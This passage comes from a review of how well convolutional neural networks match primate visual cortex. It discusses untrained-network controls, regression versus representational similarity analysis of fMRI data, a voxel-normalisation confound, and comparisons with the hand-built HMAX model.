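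Adding a mechanism did not always produce the property it was meant to explain. Centre-surround filters on their own lowered the surround modulation score from 0.820 to 0.773, and cortical magnification lowered it to 0.664. The centre-surround filters improved the score only when combined with adversarial training.

All these V1 scores come from a group of layers after ResNet-50's first filters. Pogoncheff and colleagues tried several layers of the standard network and found the best match there. The first filters, which people compare with simple cells by eye, are therefore not the part of this network that best matches V1.

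### Untrained networks as a control

A convolutional network with random weights still filters and pools an image, so testing an untrained copy shows how much of a trained network's score comes from its architecture.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, concluded that architecture contributes more than learned weights to a network's match with IT. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, a chapter of Farahat's 2025 doctoral thesis, instead reports that sufficiently complex networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual areas but not in late ones.

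*Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) shows how the regression itself can help random weights predict V1 responses. The experiment tested versions of AlexNet on the 102 V1 neurons, using all 450 images and the usual 25-component regression. Training on object labels improved predictivity only modestly over random weights, and adversarial training improved it more. A hand-built bank of oriented filters at five scales, with simple-cell and complex-cell outputs, did substantially better than all the learned networks.

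Yerxa and colleagues then limited the regression to between 5 and 1,000 units per neuron. With only a few units, the trained networks were clearly better than the random one. The random network came close to the network trained on object labels only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. Training had evidently made individual units more useful for predicting V1, and the standard benchmark had largely hidden the difference. This directly supports the objection to regression and explains how a random network can score respectably without any V1-like units.

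### When the measure decides the ranking

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Nils Leutenegger used fMRI data from three people who viewed 720 photographs. The networks had three convolutional layers, and the trained ones had learned from small CIFAR-10 images.

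Leutenegger used representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitting. It measures how different the responses to each pair of images are in the brain and in the model, then correlates the two lists of differences. For V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022.

In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the advantage disappeared when the networks received images at 32 pixels, the size used in training, instead of 224. The average brightness of each photograph alone scored 0.054, as well as any of the networks, so the test provides little evidence about filters.

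A follow-up traced the advantage mainly to how the analysis treats each voxel's average response. Suppose three voxels have averages of 10, 20 and 30. One photograph produces responses of 11, 20 and 29, and another produces 9, 20 and 31. The two patterns have a correlation of 1, so the analysis treats the photographs as identical. Subtracting the averages leaves 1, 0, −1 and −1, 0, 1, which have a correlation of −1, so the analysis then treats the photographs as different as possible.

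*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports 28 distinct versions of the analysis on the original data. Five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset, with eight people and 515 images, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under that dataset's standard normalisation. When Leutenegger left the voxel averages in, the untrained network led by 0.116, as predicted. The comparison then depended mostly on how strongly each image drove V1 overall, and when that component was removed from both brain and model, the untrained network trailed by 0.009.

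The trained network came out ahead under regression in both datasets, but a baseline that used only local brightness and contrast outperformed every network. In notes added to both earlier papers, Leutenegger says that their main results are not robust. The problem also occurs in larger networks. For four of six ImageNet architectures, two versions of the similarity analysis gave opposite and statistically clear results on whether training helps in V1.

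The rank of hand-built models also depends on the measure. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, used fMRI from eight people to compare many networks with HMAX, a hand-built model from 1999. HMAX was the best model of V1 under representational similarity analysis. When they matched individual units to voxels, HMAX was indistinguishable from the best model. The most modern networks modelled V1 no better than HMAX did, though they modelled IT better.

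Simulations can test whether a measure identifies the right model, because the experimenter knows which network produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes such a test by Han and colleagues, in which cross-validated linear regression identified most but not all of the source networks, even though the simulated data contained no noise.
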